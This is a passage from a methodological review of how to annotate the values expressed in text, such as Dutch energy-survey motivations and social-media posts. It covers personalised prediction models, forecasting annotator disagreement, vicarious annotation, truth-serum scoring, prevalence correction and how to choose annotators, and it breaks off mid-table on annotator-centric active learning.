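| Rounded average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o, same prediction for everyone | 0.294 |
| Personalised model | 0.334 |

Without further training, GPT-4o predicted a person's ratings less accurately than the ratings of another randomly chosen person did. The average of the other raters was more accurate than a single rater, so people partly agree on which values a post expresses. The fine-tuned model did about as well as the average of eight or more people. It needed no information about the individual to predict their ratings better than another person's ratings did, because the other person's ratings include their own quirks.

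The personalised model's correlation was 0.133 (66%) higher than another person's, but most of this increase, 0.093, came from predicting the consensus well. Personalisation added the remaining 0.040, a 14% improvement over the fine-tuned model.

Even this 0.040 improvement may not come entirely from personalisation. The forests were trained on five times as many posts as the fine-tuned model, so they could correct mistakes in its predictions that affected everyone. They also predict decimals, while the fine-tuned model was trained on whole numbers and probably gave many values the same rating. Breaking those ties sensibly would improve a rank correlation without using any information about the person. The researchers do not report how well the forests do without the 25 answers. Another check would be to give the forests someone else's answers. If the correlation stayed near 0.334, the improvement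 would not be due to personalisation.

All five correlations are low partly because small disagreements lower rank correlation sharply when people see few values in a post. Suppose one person gives a post 1 for caring and another gives it 1 for tolerance, and both give 0 for everything else. They agree on 17 of 19 values, but their correlation is −0.06. If both give 0 for all 19 values, they agree completely, but the correlation is undefined, and Epstein and colleagues leave such cases out. They therefore call their figures a lower bound on agreement and recommend using them only to compare methods.

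Rank correlation can also overstate agreement, because it ignores how high the ratings are. If one person rates caring 6 and tolerance 4, another rates them 2 and 1, and both rate every other value 0, the correlation is a perfect 1. The difference would matter for a website that shows users only posts that strongly express caring.

The researchers also report average errors on the six-point range, which are easier to interpret. The fine-tuned model was on average 0.76 points from the consensus, compared with 1.11 for individual raters, but these figures do not cover the personalised model. They also make rare values look uncontroversial. Raters were 0.41 points from the consensus on personal security and 1.62 on humility, but personal security had very low average ratings, which means that raters were often agreeing that it was absent.

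### Raters' own values

Epstein and colleagues also tested whether people tend to see their own values in posts. For 8 of the 19 values, people who held the value more strongly were more likely to see it in a post. These were dominance, resources, achievement, self-directed thought, self-directed action, stimulation, personal security and societal security. If there were no real connection, about one of the 19 tests would come out positive at the usual 5% threshold, so eight positive results are hard to dismiss as chance.

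The researchers suggest that people may project their own values onto what they read. Alternatively, people may notice what matters to them. Someone ambitious may be quicker to spot a real appeal to achievement, in which case their label is better than other people's. Some people may also simply give high ratings to everything, including their own values, but this would probably have produced a connection for most of the 19 values. None of the eight values that showed a connection is about caring for other people or nature, perhaps because nearly everyone holds such values strongly, which would leave too little variation to detect an effect.

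A model that predicts how a user will read a post should learn the influence of that user's own values, but the same influence is a source of bias when the aim is to find out what the post's author values. In the Dutch energy survey, an evaluator who prized self-determination might have found it in more residents' explanations than an evaluator who didn't. The researchers could have checked for this by measuring the evaluators' own values.

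### Predicting where annotators will disagree

Sometimes it is enough to know that people will read a text differently, without knowing how each person will read it. Homayounirad and colleagues suggest that researchers could collect extra labels for such texts, and that the moderator of a public debate could ask participants what they meant. They tried to predict when annotators would disagree about the ValueEval'23 arguments, using the eight most common values and the four of the 39 annotators who had labelled the most arguments in common.

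The researchers compared two ways to predict whether annotators will disagree about an argument. The inferred approach predicts each annotator's labels and flags the argument if the predictions differ. The direct approach trains a classifier for each value on whether the annotators disagreed, ignoring which annotator gave which label. They used BERT, a small language model from 2018, and the larger Llama 3.1.

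| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred, separate BERT model for each annotator | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Inferred, one Llama model given the annotator's ID | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Random guessing | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Direct, BERT | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Direct, Llama | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Precision is the share of flagged arguments that were really disputed, and recall is the share of disputed arguments that the method flagged. With the inferred approach, a mistake about any one annotator can look like disagreement. If each of four predictions has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the method will flag 34% of the arguments on which all four annotators agreed.

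The inferred approach surprisingly did worse than random guessing, but the comparison may be unfair. Disputed arguments were in the minority, so the researchers added machine-made paraphrases of them to balance the data for the direct approach. They could not do this for the inferred approach, because each argument carries labels for several values at once. Random guessing had a precision of 0.53, which equals the share of disputed arguments in the test data, so the researchers seem to have measured it on balanced data. If only a quarter of the arguments had been disputed, random guessing would have had an F1 of 0.33, slightly below the best inferred result.

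The paraphrases may also have helped the direct classifiers. If the test data contained paraphrases, and these were mostly of disputed arguments, a classifier could have scored well by recognising machine-made wording. This could explain why the direct Llama classifiers did best on the values with the fewest disputed arguments, which needed the most paraphrases. The correlation across the eight values was −0.97. The researchers suggest instead that the classifiers learned the easy cases and missed subtler ones. Testing all the methods on the original arguments alone would show whether the paraphrases helped.

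Another problem is how a disputed text is defined. Homayounirad and colleagues call an argument subjective if at least one annotator differs from the others, so a single mistake is enough, and a 3–1 split counts the same as a 2–2 split. More texts also count as subjective when there are more annotators. If everyone agrees about a value but each annotator has a 5% chance of ticking the wrong box, mistakes alone would make 19% of texts "subjective" with four annotators, 40% with ten and 64% with twenty.

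A better measure would be the share of annotator pairs that disagree. In the same example, this would average 9.5% whatever the size of the panel. It would still count slips as disagreement, so researchers would also need annotators to label some texts twice. Homayounirad and colleagues present their classifiers as a way to find texts that deserve a closer look. A flag that is sometimes wrong is acceptable for that purpose, since a mistake only leads to an unnecessary label or question.

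### Predicting value labels from a person's other labels

Another idea is to predict which values a person will see in a text from how they interpret it in other respects. *Taking a SEAT* (Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 50 motivations from the Dutch energy survey. Five computer-science students labelled each motivation's sentiment, emotions, arguments and topic (hence SEAT), as well as its values. They agreed on values barely more than expected by chance (Fleiss' kappa of 0.014), but agreed fairly well on topics (0.51).

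The researchers then asked Llama 3.1 to predict each student's value labels. Its average F1 was 0.22 when it had no information about the student. It did best when it received all four kinds of label for the motivation it was judging, plus similar motivations the same student had labelled. With nine such examples, the average F1 was 0.35, and the highest score for any student was 0.44. That student knew more about value theory than the others and may have labelled more consistently.

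In the prompts that Dobrinoiu and colleagues published, the examples also included value labels, so some of the improvement may come from showing the model how the student had labelled values before. This can't be the whole explanation, because examples with only one of the other four kinds of label hardly helped on average. But the four kinds of label also did little without examples, raising the average F1 only to 0.24. To show what made the difference, the study would need a version with examples of value labels alone and another with a different student's labels.

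The method would also be awkward to use. Before the model can predict which values someone sees in a text, that person has to read it and label its sentiment, emotions, arguments and topic. It would usually be easier to ask them which values they see.

### New texts, new people or both

A model's score depends heavily on which labels the researchers hold back for testing. Epstein and colleagues held back posts, but everyone in the test had also rated other posts in the training data, so the result measures how well the method predicts known people's readings of new posts. A social-media company would also want to know how well the method works for someone who has just joined.

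Results can depend heavily on whether the test holds back texts or annotators. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model to predict individual ratings in five datasets, on subjects such as politeness and offensiveness. When they held back texts, telling the model each annotator's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions, and giving it an ID number for each annotator improved them much more. When they held back annotators instead, both improvements almost disappeared. An ID number can't help with a new person, but demographic information could have helped if the model had learned how groups differ. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the demographic information had mainly helped with annotators whose combination of traits was unique, so the model had been using the traits as a kind of ID.

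The 25 calibration answers in Epstein and colleagues' study might work better for new people, because they show how someone rates values. But 25 answers on a detailed scale are also nearly unique to each person, so the forests could have used them partly as an ID. Only a test on people absent from the training data would show how much of the improvement carries over.

Researchers can also hold back individual labels, so that the training data include every text and every person. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) did this with 46 datasets and 15 algorithms in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*. Predictions were worse for people who often disagreed with others. On a five-point scale, each additional standard deviation of disagreement was associated with an increase of about 0.4 in squared error. The number of labels a person had given made no significant difference. Personalisation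 may therefore serve people with unusual views poorly, although some of those who often disagreed may have been careless, in which case no model could predict their labels well.

| Held back for testing | What the test measures | Situation it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Single labels | Filling gaps among known texts and people | Completing a dataset in which each person labelled only some texts |
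| Texts | Known people's readings of new texts | Adjusting the feed of an established user |
| People | New people's readings of known texts | Predicting how other residents would read a fixed set of proposals |
| Texts and people | New people's readings of new texts | Serving a user who has just joined |

When a test holds out people, the model has already learned how others labelled the same texts, so it can score well by repeating the consensus. Its score therefore needs to be compared with that of a model that has no information about the person.

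A single split of the data can provide three of these tests. If Epstein and colleagues had set aside a random fifth of the people and a fifth of the posts, about 64% of the annotations would have been left for training. Another 16% would have tested predictions for known people on new posts, 16% for new people on known posts, and 4% for new people on new posts. Even the last group would have contained about 1,300 annotations from some 216 people. The new people could have answered the calibration questions first, as new users would.

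In the Dutch survey, a resident could explain up to six choices, often with similar words and reasons. If some of her explanations are in the training data and others are in the test data, a model may do well on the test because it has learned how she writes. All of one resident's explanations should therefore go into the same part of the data, whichever annotators labelled them.

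## Asking annotators to answer for someone else

Epstein and colleagues trained a model to predict how each person would read a post. In vicarious annotation, a human annotator instead predicts how another person or group would label a text. This can help when researchers can't reach the people themselves, and Liscio and colleagues suggested it as one remedy for their energy survey, which had already finished. But the predictions are useful only if annotators know how the people whose labels they predict think, and researchers have to ask at least some of those people to find out.

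### How vicarious annotation works

Researchers first decide whose label they want annotators to predict. This can be the label of a group, such as "farmers in this municipality", or of one person, such as "the resident who wrote this". "Other people" is too vague, because no one could check a prediction about them.

The researchers then ask each annotator how she would label the text herself and, separately, how the named person or group would label it. An annotator asked only for the prediction may give her own opinion instead, and the researchers couldn't tell. Answering one question may also influence her answer to the other, so half of the annotators should make the prediction first.

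Next, the researchers collect first-person labels for the same texts from the people named, using the same list of values and matching wording. Finally, they compare these labels with the annotators' predictions and with the annotators' own labels. The second comparison shows whether asking for a prediction improved the match. Suppose an annotator's own yes/no labels match the farmers' majority on 70 of 100 texts, and she changes her answer on 20 texts when she predicts the farmers. If 12 of the changes are right and 8 are wrong, her predictions match on 74 texts. She would then seem good at predicting farmers mostly because she usually agrees with them.

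### Predicting what other people find offensive

Weerasooriya, Dutta and colleagues (2023) introduced the method for offensive language in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*. They first ran nine programs that detect offensive speech, each trained on a well-known dataset, on a sample from 92 million YouTube comments about American politics. The programs flagged very different sets of comments as offensive. The researchers then had about 20 annotators judge each of 2,310 comments, with at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six Independents per comment.

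Annotators said whether they themselves found a comment offensive and whether people with each of the other two political affiliations would. This produced nine viewpoints for each comment, three from the groups' own opinions and six from their predictions about each other. The design is efficient because Republicans' own answers, for example, also serve as the first-person labels for checking the other groups' predictions about Republicans.

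The kappa tables in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* compare the predictions with each other and with the real answers.

| Comments | Group predicted | Groups making the prediction | Agreement between the two predictions | Match with the group's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Republicans | Democrats and Independents | 0.49 | Democrats 0.37, Independents 0.35 |
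| About abortion | Democrats | Independents and Republicans | 0.57 | Independents 0.00, Republicans −0.05 |

Democrats and Independents agreed most about what Republicans would find offensive, yet neither group predicted it well. On abortion, Independents and Republicans agreed even more about what Democrats would find offensive, but their predictions matched the Democrats' answers no better than chance.

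We can roughly estimate how much of this agreement came from knowing what Republicans think. Suppose Democrats and Independents agreed only because both had some of this knowledge, and their mistakes were unrelated. If we treat kappa as a correlation, which is reasonable when the groups call similar shares of comments offensive, their predictions should agree at about 0.37 × 0.35 = 0.13. They agreed at 0.49, so most of their agreement must have had another source, such as a common stereotype or a tendency to assume that Republicans object to whatever sounds rude.

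The gap could instead reflect unreliable labels from the Republicans themselves, since as few as six people may have supplied them. If 60% of Republicans would call a comment offensive, two panels of seven Republicans would reach the same majority verdict only 59% of the time. Such noise makes every prediction look worse than it is. But for noise to explain the whole gap, agreement between two Republican panels would have to be only about 0.13/0.49, or 0.26. This is possible for such a subjective question, and only a second Republican panel could rule it out. Noise in the Democrats' answers could also have contributed to the results on abortion.

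If the mistakes are shared, recruiting more annotators of the same kind won't remove them. A majority vote among 100 Democrats would give a very stable estimate of what Democrats believe about Republicans. A research team that had no Republican labels and looked only at agreement between its annotators would probably have been reassured by the 0.49.

Weerasooriya and colleagues also gave the prediction task to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model from the first generation of ChatGPT, and it could not predict the groups' answers either. Because the model is old, this result is weak evidence about how well current models answer as members of a group.

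Offence may also be unusually hard to predict. Annotators were predicting how political opponents would react to heated comments, and people may know much more about how their neighbours would read a remark on heating bills. Groups would still differ in their readings. In their study of social-media posts, Epstein and colleagues found that Republicans were more likely than others to see several values in a given post, including hedonism, stimulation, humility and concern for nature.

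### How well people know each other's values

Psychologists have studied how accurately people judge other people's values, though mostly with questionnaires about a person or a country instead of labels on a text. The most encouraging results concern people who know each other well. *A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values versus the Big Five* (Dobewall, Aavik and colleagues, 2014) compared people's reports of their own values with ratings by someone close to them. The median correlation for Schwartz's four larger groups of values was 0.47, about the same as for personality traits (0.51). Correcting for measurement error raised it above 0.65.

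The researchers call this accuracy remarkable, and conclude that such ratings can help to validate what people report about themselves. An annotator who reads a few sentences by a stranger has much less evidence than a friend or relative who has known the person for years. Even the ratings by friends and relatives account for only about 22% of the variation in what people report (0.47 squared, without the correction).

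People seem to be worse at judging larger groups. In the first of four studies in *The Perception of Family, City, and Country Values is often Biased* (Hanel, Wolfradt and colleagues, 2018), 210 students at a German university rated from 1 to 6 how important each of Schwartz's ten values was to them, their family and their country.

| Value | Own rating | Family | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2.94 | 2.93 | 4.94 |
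| Achievement | 4.60 | 4.41 | 5.38 |
| Tradition | 4.10 | 4.13 | 4.01 |
| Self-direction | 5.46 | 4.98 | 4.48 |
| Benevolence | 5.39 | 5.16 | 4.17 |
| Universalism | 5.43 | 5.06 | 4.09 |

The students ranked power last for themselves but third for their country. They could still have been right, because students may care less about power than other Germans do. So the researchers also compared people's beliefs about others with the values that people from the same city and country reported for themselves. Across the four studies of 1,763 people in Brazil, Germany and the UK, participants underestimated how much others cared about the more important values and overestimated how much others cared about the less important ones. The errors were medium to large, and people who had spent longer in a culture made them too.

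These errors could easily affect value labels. An annotator who believes that most people care about money and status will probably predict cost-effectiveness too often when residents' answers are ambiguous. Hiring annotators who have lived in the municipality for years may not help, if long residence reduces these errors as little as Hanel and colleagues found.

The wording of the question may matter more. *On being better than average in values* reports that people in several cultures considered the values they desired more important to themselves than to others, and the values they found less desirable more important to others. The difference was larger when they compared themselves with a more abstract group. If this carries over to labelling, annotators should make smaller errors when asked about "the resident who wrote this" than about "residents in general". No one seems to have tested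 this.

Annotators may make the opposite mistake with people close to them. Ginosar Yaari, Katsoty and colleagues propose in *Wishful Perceiving* that people in close relationships see each other as sharing their own values. The German students' ratings fit this idea, since their own values correlated at 0.43 to 0.70 with the values they attributed to their families, but hardly at all with those they attributed to their country. But families do share values, so some of the resemblance must be real. An annotator's error might therefore depend on whether she thinks of the author as someone like herself or as a member of the general public. Recording her own label, and ideally her own values, would help show which is happening.

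*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to vicarious annotation of values. More than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore answered everything twice, once with their own values and judgements and once with those they believed their community recognised or expected, even if they disagreed. Because the same people gave both sets of answers, differences between the sets can't come from who took part. The two profiles were similar but not identical.

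Yao and colleagues suggest that beliefs about a community may favour its most visible norms, repeat stereotypes and lag behind changes in personal priorities. Such beliefs may still be correct, because participants reported what their community expects, and a community can expect deference to elders even if most of its members privately care little about it. Researchers who want vicarious labels have to decide whether annotators should predict what people would say for themselves or what people consider proper, and state this in the instructions.

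This study compares profiles of whole communities, and its participants did not predict how anyone would label a text. No published study seems to have asked annotators to predict which values an author would say her text expresses and then checked their predictions with the author.

### Predicting one author

Predicting a group's answers is a different task from predicting one author's. Suppose 60% of the farmers would read a proposal as a threat to their self-determination. An annotator who knows only this can predict the group's split exactly, but she will still be wrong 40% of the time when she guesses what a particular farmer would say. Errors about individuals in opposite directions can cancel out in a group estimate, but not in a prediction about a single author. However, the author wrote the text and may have revealed something about herself in it, which can help the annotator.

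The best available evidence on this task still comes from emotion annotation. In the study by Li and colleagues, strangers labeled the emotions that a post's author was expressing, in effect predicting the author's own labels. Strangers demographically similar to the author reached an average F1 of 0.32 across the emotions, compared with 0.28 for dissimilar strangers.

Both groups mostly failed by missing emotions. Strangers similar to the author found on average 29% of the emotions that authors had marked, and 38% of the emotions the strangers marked were correct. The language models tested were correct equally often but found 50% of the authors' emotions, which raised their F1 to 0.40. Human annotators might therefore do better if the instructions encouraged them to mark every emotion the author plausibly meant. Li and colleagues also cite a study closer to values, in which outsiders' readings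 of social-media users' political positions often differed from the users' own answers in opinion surveys.

A vicarious question can improve a label if the annotator knows something about the author that she would otherwise leave out. For example, an annotator who reads "our own power" as being about independence may know that villagers in the area use the phrase when they talk about working together. She would mark self-determination if asked only for her own reading, but she can mark cooperation if asked to predict the author's answer.

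Asking annotators to answer for the author doesn't give them information that only the author has. A conscientious annotator who tries to answer as the citizen who dreaded the winter bill would will still predict cost-effectiveness, not her concern for the climate, and so will nearly every other annotator. The researchers would then have a wrong label that looks like the author's own and that most annotators agree on.

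### Vicarious labels for the energy survey

In a new survey like the Dutch one, researchers could ask three matching questions about each motivation.

| Who answers | Question |
|---|---|
| Annotator, for herself | Which of these five values do you see in this motivation? |
| Annotator, for the author | Which of these five values would the resident who wrote it say it expresses? |
| Resident | Which of these five values does your motivation express? |

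Researchers have to ask the resident about the motivation she wrote. If they instead asked which values matter most to her, she might answer nature and landscape, although she had written about costs. An annotator who had correctly predicted cost-effectiveness would look wrong. The question also has to be equally concrete for the resident and the annotator, so that a difference between their answers comes from the text rather than the wording of the question.

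Annotators need an "I can't tell" option, because if they have to answer every time, their guesses will look like predictions. Li and colleagues gave theirs an "unrecognizable" option for posts to which they could not confidently assign any emotion. Researchers who offer such an option should report both how often annotators answered and how often those answers were right, since someone who answers only the easy cases will score well.

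The annotators' predictions also need a stronger baseline than chance. In the Dutch data, most labels for self-determination came from motivations for a single option, "residents do it themselves". Someone who never read the motivations could do fairly well by predicting self-determination whenever a resident had chosen that option. Researchers should check whether the predictions beat both this kind of guess and the annotators' own readings. If they beat neither, asking the vicarious question adds expense without improving the estimates.

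A vicarious label for each motivation would still not give a ranking of the resident's values. To get one, an annotator could compare pairs of values, as the two evaluators of the Dutch survey did, but predict which value the resident would put first. To check these predictions, the researchers would need some residents to make the same comparisons.

### Bayesian truth serum and surprisingly popular answers

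Other methods also ask people for both an answer and a prediction, but use the prediction differently. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data*, proposed a way to reward honest answers to questions that nobody can check. Each person gives an answer and estimates what share of the others will give each possible answer. In its simplest form, the score of someone who gives answer $k$ is

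$$\ln\frac{x_k}{\bar y_k}+\sum_j x_j\ln\frac{y_j}{x_j}$$

Here $x_j$ is the share of people who gave answer $j$, $y_j$ is this person's estimate of that share, and $\bar y_k$ is the geometric mean of everyone's estimates for answer $k$. The sum rewards accurate estimates, since it is zero for a perfect estimate and negative otherwise. The other term rewards an answer that is more common than people predicted.

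Suppose 30% of annotators say yes when asked whether a motivation shows self-determination, and the mean estimates across all annotators are 20% for yes and 80% for no. Annotators who said yes get ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41 for their answer, and those who said no get ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. An annotator who said yes and estimated that 25% would say yes loses 0.01 for her estimate, so her score is 0.40.

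Annotators do not know beforehand which answer will be more common than predicted, so this score does not simply favour minorities. The method assumes that people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An annotator who sees self-determination should therefore estimate that reading to be more common than an annotator who doesn't see it would. She should then expect her honest answer to be the one whose frequency is most likely to exceed the average prediction. Prelec proved that honesty gives the highest expected score if everyone else is honest, there are many respondents, and they all start from the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed.

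The last condition is doubtful for values, since Democrats and Republicans, or farmers and townspeople, may start with very different ideas of what others think. Most texts also have too few annotators. More fundamentally, the score rewards annotators for honestly reporting what they see. This is useful when the label should record their own readings, but an honest annotator can still be wrong about the author.

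*A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the same two questions to find the correct answer even when most people get it wrong. The method chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted. One of the paper's examples is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes and expect others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but also expect most people to say yes. If 40% say no but the average prediction was 25%, the method chooses "no", which is correct.

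The method could help with some value labels. For example, a resident of Súdwest-Fryslân might support shared solar panels because "that is what *mienskip* is for", using the Frisian word for community. Annotators who know the word would mark cooperation and expect most others to miss it. If 40% marked cooperation but annotators predicted on average that 25% would, the method would choose the better-informed minority's label, while a majority vote would discard it.

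But this method works only if one answer is correct and some annotators know it. No annotator knows that the citizen who wrote about bills was thinking of the climate, so the method cannot find her answer. It is also unsuitable when the label should describe how perceptions vary within a group. If 30% of residents see security in a proposal and people predicted 20%, the label should be 30%. Choosing "security" as the correct reading would misrepresent the other 70%.

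### Correcting a group rate with first-person labels

If some authors label their own texts, researchers can use those labels to correct the predictions for everyone else. Suppose annotators predict that 50% of motivations express cost-effectiveness in their authors' eyes. On a subset where the residents answered for themselves, the annotators said yes for 80% of the motivations that residents said did express it (sensitivity 0.8), and no for 70% of those that residents said did not (specificity 0.7). The corrected rate is

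$$\frac{\text{predicted rate}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}=\frac{0.5+0.7-1}{0.8+0.7-1}=0.4$$

Epidemiologists use this formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Counting 1,000 motivations shows why it works.

| | Resident would say yes | Resident would say no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator predicts yes | 320 | 180 | 500 |
| Annotator predicts no | 80 | 420 | 500 |
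| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The annotators miss 80 motivations and wrongly include 180, so their total is 100 too high. The correction removes this excess but doesn't identify which 260 labels are wrong. When an annotator predicts yes, there is still only a 64% chance that the resident would agree. The municipality could report that about 40% of motivations express cost-effectiveness, but it could not reliably use the same labels to determine what a particular resident meant or to rank her values.

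The corrected rate is also less certain than it looks. Suppose the subset consists of 200 randomly chosen residents with one motivation each, of whom 80 said yes and 120 said no. The annotators' sensitivity and specificity are then estimated from small samples, so the corrected rate has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, even with predictions for thousands of other motivations. Counting the 200 residents' own answers gives the same rate, 40%, with a margin of about 7 points.

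A random subset allows a better way to combine the two sources. Among the 200, residents said yes to 64% of the motivations for which annotators had predicted yes, and to 16% of those for which annotators had predicted no. Applying these rates to all the motivations gives 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.40, with a margin of about 6 points. The thousands of vicarious labels have therefore reduced the margin by only one point, though they would help more if they were more accurate.

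The formula with sensitivity and specificity is more useful when the first-person labels come from elsewhere, such as an earlier survey in which cost-effectiveness was more or less common. The researchers must then assume that annotators are equally good at predicting both sets of authors. If they are not, the formula can give impossible results. With a specificity of 0.7, for instance, a predicted rate of 25% would become −10%.

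Using the same correction for every group can also make groups look different when they aren't. Suppose 40% of motivations from the town and 40% from the countryside express cost-effectiveness, but annotators recognise it in 90% of the town motivations that express it and only 70% of the countryside ones, perhaps because most annotators live in towns. If specificity is 0.7 for both groups, annotators would label 54% of town motivations and 46% of countryside motivations as expressing cost-effectiveness. Correcting both rates with the average sensitivity of 0.8 would give 48% and 32%, increasing the false difference from 8 points to 16. To compare the two groups, the researchers need enough first-person labels from each to correct them separately.

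## Choosing who annotates and how many people are needed

The choice of annotators can change the results. For example, annotators who live in towns may miss values that people from the countryside express in their writing. Researchers usually have a fixed budget, which they can spend on labelling more texts or on having more people label each text.

### Start from the population

Kraus and Kroll argue that if users need to agree with a program's decisions, the people who label its test data should represent those users. A municipality that wants to know how residents understand a proposal therefore needs labels from residents, rather than from a group like the five computer-science students who labelled 50 of the Dutch motivations.

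Few researchers can match a population on every trait, so they need to know which traits change the labels. For a trait that divides people into two groups, the error in the panel's overall rate is

$$\text{error}=(\text{group's share of panel}-\text{group's share of population})\times(\text{group's rate}-\text{others' rate})$$

Suppose 10% of residents are farmers, and 80% of farmers but only 30% of other residents see self-determination in a text. The true rate is 35%, but a panel without farmers would give 30%, and a panel in which half are farmers would give 55%. A quota for farmers would therefore be worthwhile. Now suppose 40% of residents but only 10% of the panel are over 50, and older residents see the value five percentage points more often than younger ones. The error would be only 1.5 points, so a quota for age would make little difference.

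### How much demographics explain

Most of the evidence on which annotator traits matter comes from labels for offensive language and similar judgements, not values. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) examined ten datasets of subjective labels. Annotators' recorded traits explained 1.4% to 10.6% of the variation in labels, while differences between texts explained up to 70%.

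These percentages understate how much traits matter for disagreement, because the total variation includes differences between texts that annotators can agree on, such as one being offensive and another not. If texts explain 60% of the variation and traits explain 10%, traits explain a quarter of the remaining 40%. But the other three quarters would come from differences between people with the same recorded traits, or from noise.

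Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether demographics help to predict individual labels. The title refers to the mistake of assuming that individuals behave like the average of their group. The researchers used 111,780 labels from 5,002 Americans who had judged whether online comments were toxic, and compared three models:

- The first had a separate component for each annotator, trained on that person's labels.
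- The second added components shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation.
- The third had the same shared components but assigned people to groups at random.

No difference between the three models was statistically significant for any group. On women's labels, for example, their F1 scores were 62.23, 62.25 and 62.41 out of 100.

This result is less relevant to recruitment than it seems, because the models had already learned from each person's own labels, which someone choosing annotators usually doesn't have yet. The later study by Orlikowski and colleagues comes closer to that situation. It also tested predictions for people absent from the training data, and demographics hardly helped there either. However, the researchers point out that a 2023 study by Fleisig and others found the opposite, with demographics improving predictions of individual ratings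 and annotator IDs making them worse.

Some of the conflict may come from the choice of texts. Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) used comments on all kinds of subjects, and expected demographics to matter more for texts about the groups in question. Opposite effects can also cancel out when ratings are averaged over different kinds of text. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) cites a study in which conservative annotators rated anti-Black statements as less toxic than other people did, but rated posts in African American English as more toxic.

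Maurer and colleagues looked for such combinations of person and text in four datasets on harmful language. Their statistical model allowed each annotator to be stricter or more lenient overall. This matters because if 20 men and 20 women label 50 texts each, they produce 2,000 labels, but the sample is still only 40 people. An analysis that treats the labels as independent counts one lenient man 50 times and may mistake his leniency for a difference between men and women. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) likewise found no significant effect of gender once its model allowed for differences between individual tweets and annotators.

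In two of the four datasets, Maurer and colleagues found no trait that mattered by itself, but some combinations did. In one, hateful words affected ratings more when annotators were older. In the other, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. The researchers therefore recommend matching annotators to texts, for instance by having many women from different backgrounds label texts with slurs against women. By the same reasoning, a test on the energy survey might need extra farmers to annotate the answers about farmland, but not those about home insulation.

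Such a search can mislead. In one of their results, Hindu annotators seemed to rate texts with many slang words and misspellings as less hateful, but the researchers treated this as an artefact because more Hindus had happened to label such texts. Assigning texts to people at random makes such coincidences less likely.

### What D3CODE and DICES found

Most datasets have too few annotators to study differences between groups, but D3CODE and DICES are exceptions. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate how offensive online comments were. They recruited at least 500 people in each of eight world regions and set quotas for gender and age. Each person rated 40 comments, and each of the 4,554 comments received ratings from at least three people per region. The researchers excluded anyone who failed one of five control questions, then gave the participants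 a questionnaire about their moral values.

Davani and colleagues found that labels differed substantially between regions, with annotators from China, Brazil and Egypt differing significantly from the rest. They report that individuals' moral values shaped these differences. When they sorted annotators into six groups by moral values, each region's annotators were spread unevenly across the groups. A person's country is therefore a rough guide to their values, but a questionnaire measures them more directly.

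Maurer and colleagues later split D3CODE's annotators into two similar halves and analysed each separately. The only trait that mattered by itself in both halves was care, the moral concern with protecting people from harm. About half of all the effects they found appeared in both halves, which could happen even if every effect were real. If a real effect has a 70% chance of passing their strict test in each half, it will pass in both 49% of the time and in only one 42% of the time. About 54% of the effects found in at least one half would then appear in both.

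These results are a reason to measure annotators' own values, especially since Epstein and colleagues found that people who hold certain values more strongly also see them more often in posts. Recruiting people by their values is difficult because it requires screening them first. Researchers can more easily add a questionnaire at the end of the task, as Davani and colleagues did, and give more weight to people whose values are rarer in the panel than in the population.

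D3CODE also shows how hard it is to fill quotas. Davani and colleagues wanted at least 15% of participants in each region to be 50 or older, but in sub-Saharan Africa only 53 of 530 were. Participants had to be fluent in English and belong to an online survey panel, so the Egyptian participants, for example, do not represent Egyptians in general. The researchers also removed answers of "I do not understand this message", which excluded a larger share of answers from some groups than from others. Women chose this option more often than men, and people over 50 more often than younger people. North Americans chose it for about 6% of comments, compared with 2% for people from sub-Saharan Africa.

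DICES has fewer texts but many more ratings for each. *DICES Dataset* (2023) presents it as a way to study how different groups judge the safety of chatbot conversations. In the larger of its two parts, people rated 990 conversations, with about 72 ratings per question. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that reuses these data, describes the 173 raters as balanced by gender and between the United States and India. In the smaller part, 123 people all rated the same 350 conversations, which makes it easier to separate differences between people from differences between texts. According to Maurer and colleagues, an analysis of combinations of traits, rather than single traits, found differences between groups defined by both race and gender.

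D3CODE is better for comparing regions across thousands of comments, while DICES shows more precisely how annotators' opinions differ on a single text. Neither dataset contains value labels, so both provide only indirect evidence about which people would interpret values differently.

### Letting a program choose the annotators

In annotator-centric active learning, a program chooses who labels each text. van der Meer and colleagues developed the method because ordinary active learning only selects texts and assumes that one authority can supply the correct label. Their procedure has five steps:

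1. Randomly chosen annotators label a first batch of texts, and the researchers train a model on these labels.
2. The program selects the next texts, either at random or by the model's uncertainty.
3. It selects one annotator for each of these texts.
4. The annotators label the texts, and the researchers train the model again.
5. The researchers repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the version of the model that best predicts the spread of labels on a separate set of texts.

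They compared four rules for the third step.

| Rule | Annotator selected |
|---|---|
| Random | Anyone available |
| Label minority | The person who has most often given the label that is rarest so far |
| Semantic diversity | The person whose earlier texts least resemble the new one |
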